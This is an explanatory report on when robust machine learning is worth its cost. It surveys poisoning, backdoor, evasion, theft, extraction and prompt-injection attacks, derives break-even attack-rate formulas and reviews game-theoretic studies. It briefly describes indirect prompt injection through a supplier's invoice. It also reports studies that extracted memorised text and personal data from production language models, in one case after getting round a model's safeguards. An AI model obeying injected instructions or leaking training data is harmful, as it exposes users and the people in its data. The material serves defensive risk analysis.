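# Return on investment in robust machine learning: deciding whether a model is worth defending against attack

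## What is being decided: attacks on models, robust models and the case against them

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to screen card payments, and email providers use them to filter spam. Companies of all kinds now use large language models, which generate text, to answer customers or summarise documents. Because a model relies on statistical patterns in data, an attacker can try to make it fail with inputs or planted training examples that exploit those patterns. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and defences against them.

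A robust model has been trained or guarded so that attackers cannot reliably make it do what they want. Robustness comes in degrees, and no model is immune to attack. A robust model costs money to build and is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, so an organisation must decide whether to accept these known drawbacks now to avoid a loss that may never come. That decision depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which varies with who can access the model and what data it was trained on.

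### Six kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on a model's training from attacks on a finished model.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that any model built on it misbehaves. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft security guide, gives the example of a company that scrapes oil-futures data from a well-known website. Anyone who breaks into that site can feed the company's model any figures they like. Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, while a backdoor leaves the model working normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.

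In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that a deployed model will get wrong, as when a fraudster adjusts a card payment until the screening model lets it through. Laboratory attacks use optimisation algorithms to find changes too small for a person to notice, but criminals often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found that 100 of these were adversarial examples that attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

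Several attacks extract information instead of causing a wrong answer. Model theft, also called extraction or distillation, means copying a model's abilities by querying it and training another model on its answers. For example, a rival could send many sentences to a translation service and train its own translator on the replies. Training-data extraction recovers records that a model learned from. A language model trained on customer emails might complete the opening words of a message with a real person's phone number. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training set, but even that can expose private information. An insurer that infers that an applicant's file was in the training data of a model for a rare disease has probably learned the diagnosis.

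Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow the attacker's instructions. It works because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker may type the text directly. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the text in material the model will process. For instance, a supplier's invoice might contain a line telling an AI accounts assistant to approve payment. The victim of an indirect injection is often the model's own user.

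How well these attacks work depends partly on what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker can send inputs and see outputs, as any customer of an online service can, but knows little or nothing else. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's design, parameters, defences and training data. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, or correctly guess that a company started from a popular public image model. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a model performs in the worst case, and Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. Recent black-box methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge and use the result against the real target.

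### Adversarial training and differential privacy

Adversarial training is the best-known way of making a model resist evasion. An evasion attack A is usually defined as changing an input x into A(x), with the size of the change limited by ‖A(x) − x‖ ≤ ε, so that the model's answer f(A(x)) is no longer the correct answer y. At each step, adversarial training searches within this limit for the version of a training example that the current model handles worst, then updates the model on that version with the correct label. The model learns to keep its answer steady under small changes like those used in training. The repeated search adds a lot of computation to training. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually falls too, partly because the model stops using weak correlations that help prediction but that an attacker can exploit. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among three classes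 of defence that have proved resilient. The others are randomised smoothing, which takes the most common prediction over many noisy copies of an input, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no change within a limit alters the answer. Many other proposals have failed under stronger attacks, including thirteen in a single study.

Differential privacy protects the training data. It guarantees that, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any given result from an algorithm differs by a factor of at most e^ε. (This ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the limit on changes above.) At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether one person's record was present. The usual method in model training, DP-SGD, caps how far a single record can move the model at each step and adds random noise. The guarantee limits membership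 inference and the reconstruction of records, but the noise reduces accuracy, and practitioners often accept a large ε. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, which under the basic definition allows a factor of more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee alone is weak. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also recommend empirical audits, such as planting artificial records in the training set and checking whether the model leaks them. They add that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model theft, because it protects only the data.

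### Security, robustness and the three choices

Both techniques change the model itself, but a good deal of protection comes from outside it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) separates security from robustness. Security covers how an organisation maintains, validates and deploys a model. Robustness is the model's own resistance to attack, and it has a separate cost. For example, Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it learn from its conversations, and users taught it to produce racist posts in less than a day. Having a person review the incoming data and approve each update would have made that much harder, at a small fraction of the cost of making Tay robust.

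An organisation that has identified a possible attack can pay for robustness, which brings both the robustness premium (the extra cost of building and maintaining the model) and the accuracy penalty. It can use another control instead, such as an identity check before anyone may query the model. Or it can accept the risk, which means recording a decision to leave it in place because reducing it would cost more than it saves. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend a tolerable level of risk because they say it depends too heavily on the application, so the organisation has to work it out for itself.

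### The argument that most companies can do without

Raff and colleagues think one of the cheaper options is right for most companies. They are affiliated with the security firm CrowdStrike, Syracuse University and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and they draw on published research and their own experience of designing systems. Their paper began as a 2023 preprint. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) published a revised version under the same title at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and kept the thesis that most real-world applications may not immediately need robust models.

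The first objection to robust models is cost. A robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary one, and it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs every day, whether or not anyone attacks. A simple formula that weighs these costs against the losses from attacks favours the ordinary model unless attacks are frequent or unusually costly.

They then argue that an attacker usually has an easier way to get the same result. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could in theory alter a scan so that a model misreads it, but anyone with that much access could edit the medical record instead. Malware authors can get past antivirus software without machine learning, using off-the-shelf "packing" tools that scramble a program's contents. Even where a threat is real, a control outside machine learning may be the better defence. In China, fraudsters used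 stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's facial recognition and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have had the office use fingerprints, or hand out cryptographic keys in person.

The evidence for rarity is weaker than the argument for it. It consists of eight cases, drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In these cases, robust methods were most useful in two situations: after a break-in had exposed the model, and where a company shipped the model to users who could take it apart. Cylance, an antivirus maker, was in the second situation because anyone could install and study its product. But the selection excludes incidents in which people did all the work by hand, such as the attack on the chatbot Tay, even though these can also cost a company money. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as the first real-world poisoning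 attack, alongside mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware-sharing service VirusTotal.

Two further claims concern the likelihood of attack, and they matter most to an organisation assessing its own model. The first is that a model trained only on publicly available data, with no personal information, is an unlikely target for theft because the data gives a thief no competitive advantage. The second is that an internal model, which no customer interacts with, is less likely to face evasion than, for example, a fraud model whose inputs come from possibly hostile customers. Raff and colleagues give each claim a single sentence and offer no data for either. Both are plausible but narrow. The first is about theft and the second about evasion, so a spam filter built entirely from public emails could be worthless to a thief and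 still face constant evasion attempts. The first claim also depends on the value of the data, which is different from the value of the finished model.

The paper uses the claims in a grid that crosses three types of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge. Its term "inversion" covers both training-data extraction and model theft. In each cell, p is the attack rate (the share of all the model's predictions that are attacks), z is the accuracy penalty and D is the robustness premium.

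| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (p ≈ 0, z large, D large) | Unrealistic (p ≈ 0, z large, D large) | Impractical (p ≈ 0, z large, D large) |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable (p low, z low, D low) | Solvable (p low, z low, D low) | Impractical (p ≈ 0, z high, D infinite) |
| Evasion | Realistic (p low, z low, D large) | Realistic (p medium, z medium, D large) | Impractical (p ≈ 0, z large, D large) |

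An attack is "realistic" if an attacker can expect to succeed with measurable effect and a robust model would be an important part of the defence. Even then, the paper suggests that a company may do better to put robustness off. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but readily available techniques other than a robust model, mainly differential privacy, deal with them very effectively. "Unrealistic" attacks are not practical in most cases and are unlikely unless the company is negligent. "Impractical" attacks require so much inside information that they aren't worth the attacker's effort. All white-box attacks get this label, on the reasoning that someone who knows that much has probably already broken into the company, which makes a robust model a second line of defence. Grey-box attackers do worse than laboratory results imply. Raff and colleagues cite tests in realistic conditions where these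 attackers succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

Raff and colleagues describe the values in the grid as "inferred by the scenario and our judgment"; none was measured. The 2025 version adds to the preprint a passage that limits the grid to the generic or average company and allows that an attack that is impractical against such a company may be a realistic concern for a particular one. This is a substantial concession, because each reader's company will differ from the average in some way.

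Several cells look doubtful even as averages. The grid sets the risk of poisoning at about zero by multiplying an attack rate near zero by a large cost per attack (c_a), but that product need not be small. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 million loss is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The poisoning row also fits a company that trains once on curated data much better than one that keeps retraining on what outsiders send in, as Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal all did. The "solvable" label covers attacks with different remedies. Differential privacy is a remedy for training-data extraction, but Raff and colleagues claim only that it can slow down theft, and Vassilev and colleagues find that it guarantees no protection there. Attackers also no longer need to break in to get white-box knowledge when a company builds on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. The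 grid, which dates from 2023 and suits models that sort inputs into categories, has no row for prompt injection, the most obvious exposure for an organisation running a language model that processes outside documents.

The paper exempts some organisations from its advice. Governments face hostile states with the resources to try many routes at once. Banks and other financial institutions face constant attack because the rewards are high. Commercially successful suppliers of models that other companies build into their products are exposed because a hacker who compromises the supplier can reach every customer. Hospitals hold sensitive data but are not exempt, because criminals currently get more from ransomware for less effort. For the exempt groups, Raff and colleagues recommend cataloguing the plausible attacks on each model, making the most exposed models more robust, and changing business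 processes to reduce the remaining risk.

Other companies can postpone defending their models, but Raff and colleagues want robustness to be at least part of every company's long-term plan, because attacking the model will eventually become the cheapest way in as ordinary security improves. The companies that should not wait include any institution that offers attackers a high-value reward, as well as those in the listed sectors. A company cannot tell whether it is one of them until it has estimated what a successful attack would be worth.

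## The break-even attack rate

An organisation deciding whether a robust model is justified needs to know how often attacks occur as well as how much a successful one would cost. The break-even attack rate is the share of a model's predictions that must be attacked before a robust model costs less overall than an ordinary one. Simple accounting gives this rate and shows which estimates matter most.

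### Deriving the rule

Suppose a model makes N predictions in a year and a share p of its inputs are attacks. The rest, a share of 1 − p, come from honest users. The ordinary model has accuracy A on honest inputs, so it gets a share 1 − A of them wrong, and each of these mistakes costs c_n. Attacks succeed against it at the rate s0, and each success costs c_a. Its expected loss per prediction is

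(1 − p)·(1 − A)·c_n + p·s0·c_a

A robust model gives up accuracy z, so it gets 1 − A + z of the honest inputs wrong. Attacks succeed against it at a lower rate, s1. The organisation also pays the robustness premium D for the year, which adds D/N to the cost of each prediction:

(1 − p)·(1 − A + z)·c_n + p·s1·c_a + D/N

Both expressions contain the mistakes that the ordinary model makes anyway, and these cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The robust model is the cheaper choice when

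c_a·p·(s0 − s1) > c_n·(1 − p)·z + D/N

The left side is the loss from attacks that would beat the ordinary model but not the robust one. The right side is the price of stopping them, which consists of the extra mistakes on honest inputs and the premium. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the break-even attack rate:

p* = (c_n·z + D/N) / (c_a·(s0 − s1) + c_n·z)

In an example with invented figures, a lender's model screens 100,000 loan applications a year with 95% accuracy. An ordinary mistake costs the lender $500 on average, and a fraudster who fools the model into approving a loan costs it $10,000. A robust version would be 92% accurate. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while 8% of attacks would fool the robust one. The robust model would make about 3,000 more ordinary mistakes a year, costing $1.5 million, but would save the lender an average of $9,200 on each attack.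 The lender would therefore need about 163 attacks a year, or 0.16% of applications, to break even. If the robust model also cost $500,000 a year more to build and maintain, the break-even number would rise to about 217.

The premium matters less as volume grows. It adds $5 to each of the lender's applications, but would add only five cents to each if there were 10 million. The cost per input of lost accuracy doesn't fall with volume, because it recurs with every honest input. At very low volumes, D/N can exceed c_a·(s0 − s1), and the robust model then loses money even if every input is an attack. D and N must cover the same period, so if N is a year's inputs, a company that retrains every quarter has to count four rounds of robust training in D.

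The rule depends on s0 and s1 only through their difference. A robust model can be worth buying even if half of all attacks on it succeed, provided that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. A robust model that stops 95% of attacks adds little if the ordinary model already stops 90%.

Evasion fits this calculation well because evasion attacks arrive as inputs, mixed in with the honest ones. A thief who copies a model or recovers its training records may need to succeed only once, and a share of predictions describes that badly. For such events the yearly attack probability q takes the place of p, and protection pays when

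q·c_a·(s0 − s1) > N·c_n·z + D

Suppose a model makes a million predictions a year, an ordinary error costs 50 cents, and differential privacy lowers accuracy by one percentage point and costs $20,000 a year to run. The 10,000 extra errors cost $5,000, which brings the total cost of the protection to $25,000 a year. If a leak would cost $2 million and the protection stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, it breaks even when the probability of a leak without it is 2.5% a year.

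### Raff and colleagues' version

The formula in Raff and colleagues is a special case of this rule. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so s0 = 1. Their text also assumes that every attack on the robust model fails, but their equation gives the robust model the same error rate on attacked inputs as on honest ones, which makes s1 equal to 1 − A + z. The equation is more sensible than the text, since even a model that an attacker cannot steer will misread some of what the attacker sends. With these values s0 − s1 becomes A − z. If an ordinary error and a successful attack cost the same, the rule without the premium reduces to

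p* = z/A

In one example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. The accuracy penalty for robustness can then be at most 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building.

Anyone who copies their equations into a spreadsheet should correct two slips. The simplified break-even equation has c_n standing alone where c_n·z belongs. It should read

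p·c_a·z + c_n·z = p·(c_a·A + c_n·z)

With equal costs the printed version gives an attack rate of 1/A, which is more than 100%, while the corrected one gives z/A as they intended. The version that includes the premium has a minus sign where a plus is needed. It subtracts the losses from attacks that succeed against the robust model, as if the company earned money each time. With the sign corrected, their final result for equal costs holds:

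c_n = D/(A·p − z)

This is the smallest cost per error at which the robust model pays for itself, but only if D is the premium per prediction. Suppose attacks made up 5% of the lender's applications and every kind of error cost the same. The denominator would be 0.0475 − 0.03 = 0.0175, so a premium of $5 per application would give a threshold of about $286 per error. Setting D to the whole $500,000 would give $28.6 million per error, a threshold so high that no lender would defend its model.

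The denominator is negative when the attack rate is below z/A. Below that rate, a robust model loses money however expensive errors are, because more expensive errors increase the cost of its extra mistakes and the savings from the attacks it stops in the same proportion. Only a difference between c_a and c_n can change this result.

The formula given by Raff and colleagues implies that, for a given accuracy penalty, companies with more accurate models gain more from defending them. With equal costs, the gain per prediction is c_n·(A·p − z) minus the premium, so it rises with A, the accuracy of the ordinary model. For a penalty of three points, the break-even rate is 3.2% when the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 4.3% when it is 70% accurate. The robust version of the weaker model would be right only 67% of the time, so it would misread a third of the attacked inputs even if the attacker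 had no influence over it. Raff and colleagues nevertheless say that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and they count this against robust models because a model that is already poor would become poorer still.

Both of the paper's assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, because real attacks sometimes fail against ordinary models, and they succeed against robust models more often than those models make chance errors. When costs are equal, z/A is therefore the lowest the break-even rate can be. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) shows how far above z/A the real rate can be. It tests nine attacks on a large collection of image classifiers, some defended and some not. All nine are transfer attacks, which the attacker prepares on a substitute model, or surrogate,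 and submits to the target once.

On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary models averaged 94.0% accuracy and the defended ones 87.7%, so z/A is 6.7%. The strongest attack against each group produced error rates of 98.4% for the ordinary models and 29.5% for the defended ones, and the full formula gives a break-even rate of 8.4%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, average accuracy fell from 75.8% for the ordinary models to 71.7% for the defended ones, so z/A is 5.4%. The strongest attacks produced error rates of 71.1% and 36.5% respectively, and the full formula gives 10.6%. These figures are rough because the defended and ordinary groups contain different models instead of matched pairs, but they suggest that a company relying on z/A could set its threshold at about half the right level.

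### When an attack costs more than an ordinary mistake

Assuming that an attack costs the same as an ordinary error simplifies the algebra, but Raff and colleagues themselves call this unrealistic. Their example is a loan that a model approves in error. An honest borrower may return the money, or a court can make them, but an attacker may already have laundered it or moved it to a country that won't cooperate. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs could differ by orders of magnitude, which could make a robust model worthwhile.

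Keeping their assumptions about attack success and leaving out the premium, the break-even rate with unequal costs is

p* = c_n·z / (c_a·(A − z) + c_n·z)

With A = 0.95 and z = 0.03, the break-even attack rate is about 3.2% when the two costs are equal and about 0.16% when a successful attack costs twenty times as much as an ordinary error. The second case applies to the lender. If a fraudulent loan cost it only $500, the robust model would be justified only at almost 3,200 attacks a year, instead of 163.

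One column of the table adds a premium per prediction equal to 1% of the cost of an ordinary error, which is the premium the lender pays. The last column has no premium but assumes a much less effective robust model, with attacks succeeding only 25 percentage points less often than against the ordinary model.

| Cost of a successful attack, as a multiple of an ordinary error | Break-even rate, no premium | With a premium of 1% of an ordinary error | No premium, attack success falls by only 25 points |
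|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 0.86% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.16% | 0.22% | 0.60% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.12% |

The cost of an attack, c_a, matters more than the other estimates mainly because it varies so widely. Once attacks are expensive, doubling c_a roughly halves the break-even rate. A mediocre defence raises that rate by a factor of less than four, while a serious fraud can easily cost a hundred times as much as a nuisance. Conversely, if an organisation believes that one prediction in 10,000 is an attack, an attack has to cost it about 330 times as much as an ordinary error before the robust model in the first column is worth using.

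The cost of an ordinary error needs as much care as the cost of an attack, because the rule uses only the cost of the extra errors that robustness causes, and these may all be of one kind. A stricter fraud model might miss no more fraud but turn away more good customers, and a lost customer usually costs less than a missed fraud. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) gives false alarms their own cost, separate from the loss an attack causes and from the probability that a user is an attacker. If the lender's extra errors were all refusals of good applicants, each losing $100 in profit, its cost ratio would be 100 and its break-even number, before the premium, would fall from 163 attacks a year to 33.

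The formula in Raff and colleagues is not enough to justify their advice to most companies. Their grid describes the rate of black-box evasion as low and the cost of such an attack as anywhere from low to high. Most people would call an attack rate of 0.5% low, but it is about a sixth of the break-even rate when an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, and three times the break-even rate when an attack costs twenty times as much. The advice therefore also depends on a judgement that most companies face attacks that are rare, low-cost to them, or both.

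### Attackers who decide whether to attack

So far the attack rate has been fixed. In practice attackers decide whether to attack, and a company's defences can affect that decision. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) models this as a game between one defender and one attacker. In the simplest version, the defender chooses between an ordinary and a robust model, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. Neither knows the other's choice in advance.

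For the attacker, each attempt costs an amount O, mostly for the computing needed to craft the input and any fee for querying the model. A successful attempt brings a reward R₊. A failed one may carry a penalty R₋, for instance because it helps the defender to recognise the attacker. If attempts succeed at a rate s, the average gain from one attempt is s·R₊ − (1 − s)·R₋ − O. This is positive when s is greater than a threshold

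μ = (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

An attacker who gains $100 from a success, spends $1 on each attempt and loses nothing by failing breaks even when 1% of attempts succeed. If each failure also costs the attacker $400, the break-even rate rises to about 80%. Samsinger and colleagues think real attackers are much closer to the first case. They argue that most such crimes go unpunished because laws, enforcement and forensic tools are lacking, and that computing costs little compared with the reward. With μ close to zero, a rational attacker attacks whenever there is a slight chance of success.

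The game caps the share of inputs that the attacker can control at r_max. An attacker with a low threshold attacks all of those inputs, so the defender should expect an attack rate of r_max.

The defender compares how many inputs each model gets right overall, counting honest and attacked inputs together. Let Δacc be the accuracy on honest inputs that the robust model gives up, and let Δrob be the accuracy on attacked inputs that it gains. The two models do equally well when the share of attacks is

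Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

Δacc is the accuracy penalty z, and Δrob is s0 − s1. The expression is the break-even rate derived above, with equal costs and no premium. Samsinger and colleagues therefore advise leaving a model undefended whenever r_max is no higher than this rate. Following this advice doesn't require predicting the attacker's behaviour, because even an attacker who uses every opportunity cannot exceed r_max.

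The game leaves out part of the premium. It assumes that the cost of building a model is the same whichever model the defender chooses, either because the training costs are equal or because the cost of setting up the whole system is much larger. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the computing costs of adversarial training. The game does allow the robust model to cost more per prediction. Randomised smoothing, for example, can increase that cost by orders of magnitude, which raises the switch point.

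Samsinger and colleagues' main example uses a network that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy. Adversarial training reduced that to 87.3%, but the network still classified 45.8% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even attack rate at about 17%.

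On the most natural reading, the accuracies give a break-even rate slightly below 17%. The robust network loses 7.9 points on honest images. If the attack fools the ordinary network every time, the robust network gains 45.8 points on attacked images, and the break-even rate is 7.9/(7.9 + 45.8), or 14.7%. For the rate to reach 17%, the ordinary network would still have to get about 7% of attacked images right. On either figure, the robust network is better only when more than about one image in seven is an attack.

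Another version of the analysis uses a faster form of adversarial training that repeats each batch of images m times. At attack rates below about 10%, the ordinary model is best. Between roughly 10% and 30%, a lightly defended model with m = 2 is best, and above 30%, a more strongly defended model with m = 8 is best. The models with m = 4 and m = 10 are never the best choice. A company that expects some attacks may therefore do better with a moderately robust model than with the most robust one available.

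These switch points look high because the game gives every error the same cost. Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge this and leave unequal costs to later work. In their example, if a successful attack costs twenty times as much as an ordinary error, the switch point drops from 14.7% to about 0.9%. They suggest that a realistic r_max could be as low as 1%. At that level, the ordinary network is clearly better if all errors cost the same, while the robust one is slightly better, before any premium, if attacks cost twenty times as much.

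### When neither side has a settled choice

For most values of μ, the attacker makes the same decision whichever model the defender uses. If the threshold is below the success rate against the robust model, attacking is profitable against both models. If it is above the success rate against the ordinary model, attacking is profitable against neither. If it is between the two success rates, attacking is profitable only against the ordinary model.

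The attacker whose failures cost $400 profits only if more than 80.2% of attacks succeed. Attacks succeed 54.2% of the time against the robust CIFAR-10 network and, assuming as before, every time against the ordinary one, so this attacker would attack only the ordinary network. If the defender always used the ordinary network, the attacker would attack, and the defender would want to switch to the robust one. The attacker would then stop, and the defender would want to switch back to the ordinary network because it is more accurate.

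If the attacker controls a larger share of inputs than the switch point, the game has one stable outcome here, in which both sides mix their choices. The defender uses the ordinary model (μ − s1)/(s0 − s1) of the time, or about 57% in the example. The attacker's average success rate then equals μ, so attacking and staying away are equally profitable. The attacker attacks 14.7% of inputs, which is the switch point, where the defender has no reason to prefer either model. A harsher penalty for failed attacks would not reduce this attack rate, but it would let the defender use the ordinary model more often.

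Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this happens much in practice. They think a threshold in the middle range is unlikely, and the balance is fragile, since a small change in either side's behaviour gives the other a reason to abandon the mixture. For a company choosing a model, the mixture is mostly useful as a warning that an attack rate measured while one model is in use may not hold after the company replaces it.

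### Why the two accounts of attackers differ

Samsinger et al. and Raff et al. both conclude that many organisations should keep an ordinary model, but they describe nearly opposite attackers. In Samsinger et al.'s game, the attacker almost always attacks and is limited only by the number of inputs within reach. In Raff et al.'s account, most potential attackers never attack the model. The difference comes largely from how each paper treats the cost of preparing an attack and the attacker's other options.

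Preparing an attack can be expensive. An attacker may need to study the target, steal its model or train a surrogate, and pay for hardware and skilled people. In the game, the attacker bears these costs even without making a single attempt, on the assumption that anyone considering an attack has already spent time investigating the target and building a prototype. No later decision can recover these sunk costs, so they do not affect the attacker's choice.

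Suppose preparation costs $50,000 and allows 600 attempts. Each attempt costs $1, and half of them succeed, bringing $100 each. The attempts together earn $29,400 after their own costs. An attacker who has already paid for the preparation should therefore go ahead, but one who has not yet paid should stay away, because the whole project would lose $20,600. The game describes an attacker who has already paid. Raff and colleagues consider one who has not, and who also compares the attack with easier routes to the same end, such as editing a medical record or packing a piece of malware. In the game, the attacker can only attack the model or earn nothing.

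Raff and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to model theft. When researchers copied a translation service, they covered only one pair of languages. A commercial service handles more than 100 languages, so to copy all of it a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times and collect real sentences for each language. Raff and his co-authors argue that building a translator from scratch would be about as easy.

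Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about preparation costs is open to dispute. How well it fits depends on the attacker. A criminal group that uses one method against many companies spreads the cost of preparation, so it spends almost nothing on preparation per victim. Published tools have the same effect, and Fenaux and colleagues used publicly available code for all nine of their attacks. The assumption fits badly when an attacker would have to study one company's unusual internal model from scratch.

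Whether an attacker has an easier route depends on what the model protects. A criminal has to get past a fraud model to reach the money, though perhaps with a stolen identity instead of a crafted input. A model that sorts a hospital's scans protects little that an intruder could not change directly. Raff's argument is strong for the hospital model and much weaker for the fraud model.

Because the rule is linear in p, an organisation that must choose one model for the whole year can combine the two accounts and consider only the average attack rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable attacker finds the model worth attacking, and that such an attacker would control 1% of its inputs. The average attack rate is then 0.1%. For the CIFAR-10 networks with a cost ratio of twenty, this is well below the break-even rate of 0.9%, so the ordinary network is the better choice. If the attacker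 were certain to come, the rate would be 1% and the robust network would be slightly better, so the choice in cases like this depends on the disagreement about attackers.

### Cheap attacks and hidden models

A later version of the game replaces some of these assumptions with measurements. Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024), in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, let each side choose among any number of actions and distinguish white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. They tested three model architectures, two training procedures and four attacks in several variations, some computed directly on the target model and others transferred from another model. The tests produced 300 combinations of accuracy, robustness and computing cost for both sides, which they used in the game under a wide range of settings.

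They found that a rational attacker may well use attacks that need little computation, which earlier research had dismissed as irrelevant in practice. Examples include attacks that run only a few steps of optimisation and universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that fool a model on many inputs and so need to be computed only once. Such attacks reduce O and therefore the threshold μ, which supports the game's depiction of an attacker as willing to try. However, the finding concerns computing costs, and Raff's attacker stays away mainly because other routes are easier.

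The result also affects which attack success rates belong in the break-even formula. Researchers usually report the strongest attack they can find. An attacker who considers cost might prefer a weaker attack that is almost free, in which case s0 and s1 should be the success rates of that attack.

Merkle and colleagues conclude that a rational defender would hide as much of its infrastructure as possible. Earlier results from Madry and colleagues suggest why. A seven-step attack prepared with full knowledge of their robust CIFAR-10 network left it 50.0% accurate, while the same attack prepared on a separately trained copy left it 64.2% accurate. Keeping the parameters private lowers s1 at little cost. It usually lowers s0 too, so it can either strengthen or weaken the case for buying a robust model.

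Fenaux and colleagues tested a much narrower kind of secrecy, in which the company conceals only whether it has defended its model. An attacker who knows whether the model is defended can choose a surrogate of the same kind, which generally works better. The researchers compared a game in which both sides choose at once with one in which the attacker already knows the defender's choice. In one ImageNet example, an attacker who knew the model was defended caused errors on 36.41% of images. A defender who kept the choice secret and used an undefended model about a fifth of the time reduced the error rate to 36.07%.

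Across nine attacks and two sets of images, disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 and left it 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. These losses are small compared with the benefit of defending the ImageNet models, which reduced their error rate under the strongest attacks by 35 points. A company therefore loses little by admitting that it defends a model, provided that it doesn't reveal how.

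Disclosing a defence may even help the defender. If the attacker whose failures cost $400 knows that the defender will always use the robust CIFAR-10 network, attacking doesn't pay, so no attacks come and the network is right 87.3% of the time. In the mixed outcome, where the attacker has to guess, the defender's overall accuracy is 81.2%. Disclosure can never benefit the defender in the game that Fenaux and colleagues analyse, because there the attacker always attacks and gains exactly what the defender loses. But a company whose attackers have something to lose, such as an account they cannot easily replace, can gain by announcing that it has a defence and keeping the details private.

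## Judging likelihood from the training data: personal, proprietary or public

A model's training data affects who might want to extract the records it was trained on or the abilities it gained from them. In both cases, an organisation needs to estimate q, the yearly probability of attack. Nobody publishes reliable values of q for different kinds of data, so the organisation has to reason from who would want what the model holds, what it would cost to get it through the model, and whether anyone has already done so.

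### Personal data

A model trained on customer emails, medical files or payment histories may retain traces of them. Identity thieves might want the contact details and account numbers, and an insurer might want to learn one person's diagnosis. People also want to know whether a company used their data.

Large commercial models still reproduce text they have memorised. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening words of well-known books and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, without any attempt to get round their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96% after the researchers got round its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. A famous novel is much easier to extract than a customer's record that appears once in the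 training data, because copies and quotations of the novel recur across the web and models memorise repeated text most readily.

The clearest estimate of what it costs to extract personal information comes from an older experiment. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes began to output its training data. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages, or about two cents each, and nearly 17% of the outputs that the researchers tested contained memorised personal information. A provider can block that prompt, and OpenAI has long since replaced the model. But the experiment suggests that the cost of queries will not deter someone who finds a similar flaw.

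The limited usefulness of the results might deter an attacker. Researchers who extracted memorised passages from a model could not choose whose details came out, and they confirmed that a passage was memorised by finding it in a large archive of web pages. Those passages were therefore already public. A model tuned on a company's private emails could release records that exist nowhere else, but a thief would have no archive to check them against and could not easily tell a real phone number from one the model had invented.

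Membership inference is harder against large models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods, in which the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Against language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters in practical settings, the attack scored a record from the training set above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training the reference models is also expensive, and almost no one could afford it for the largest commercial models.

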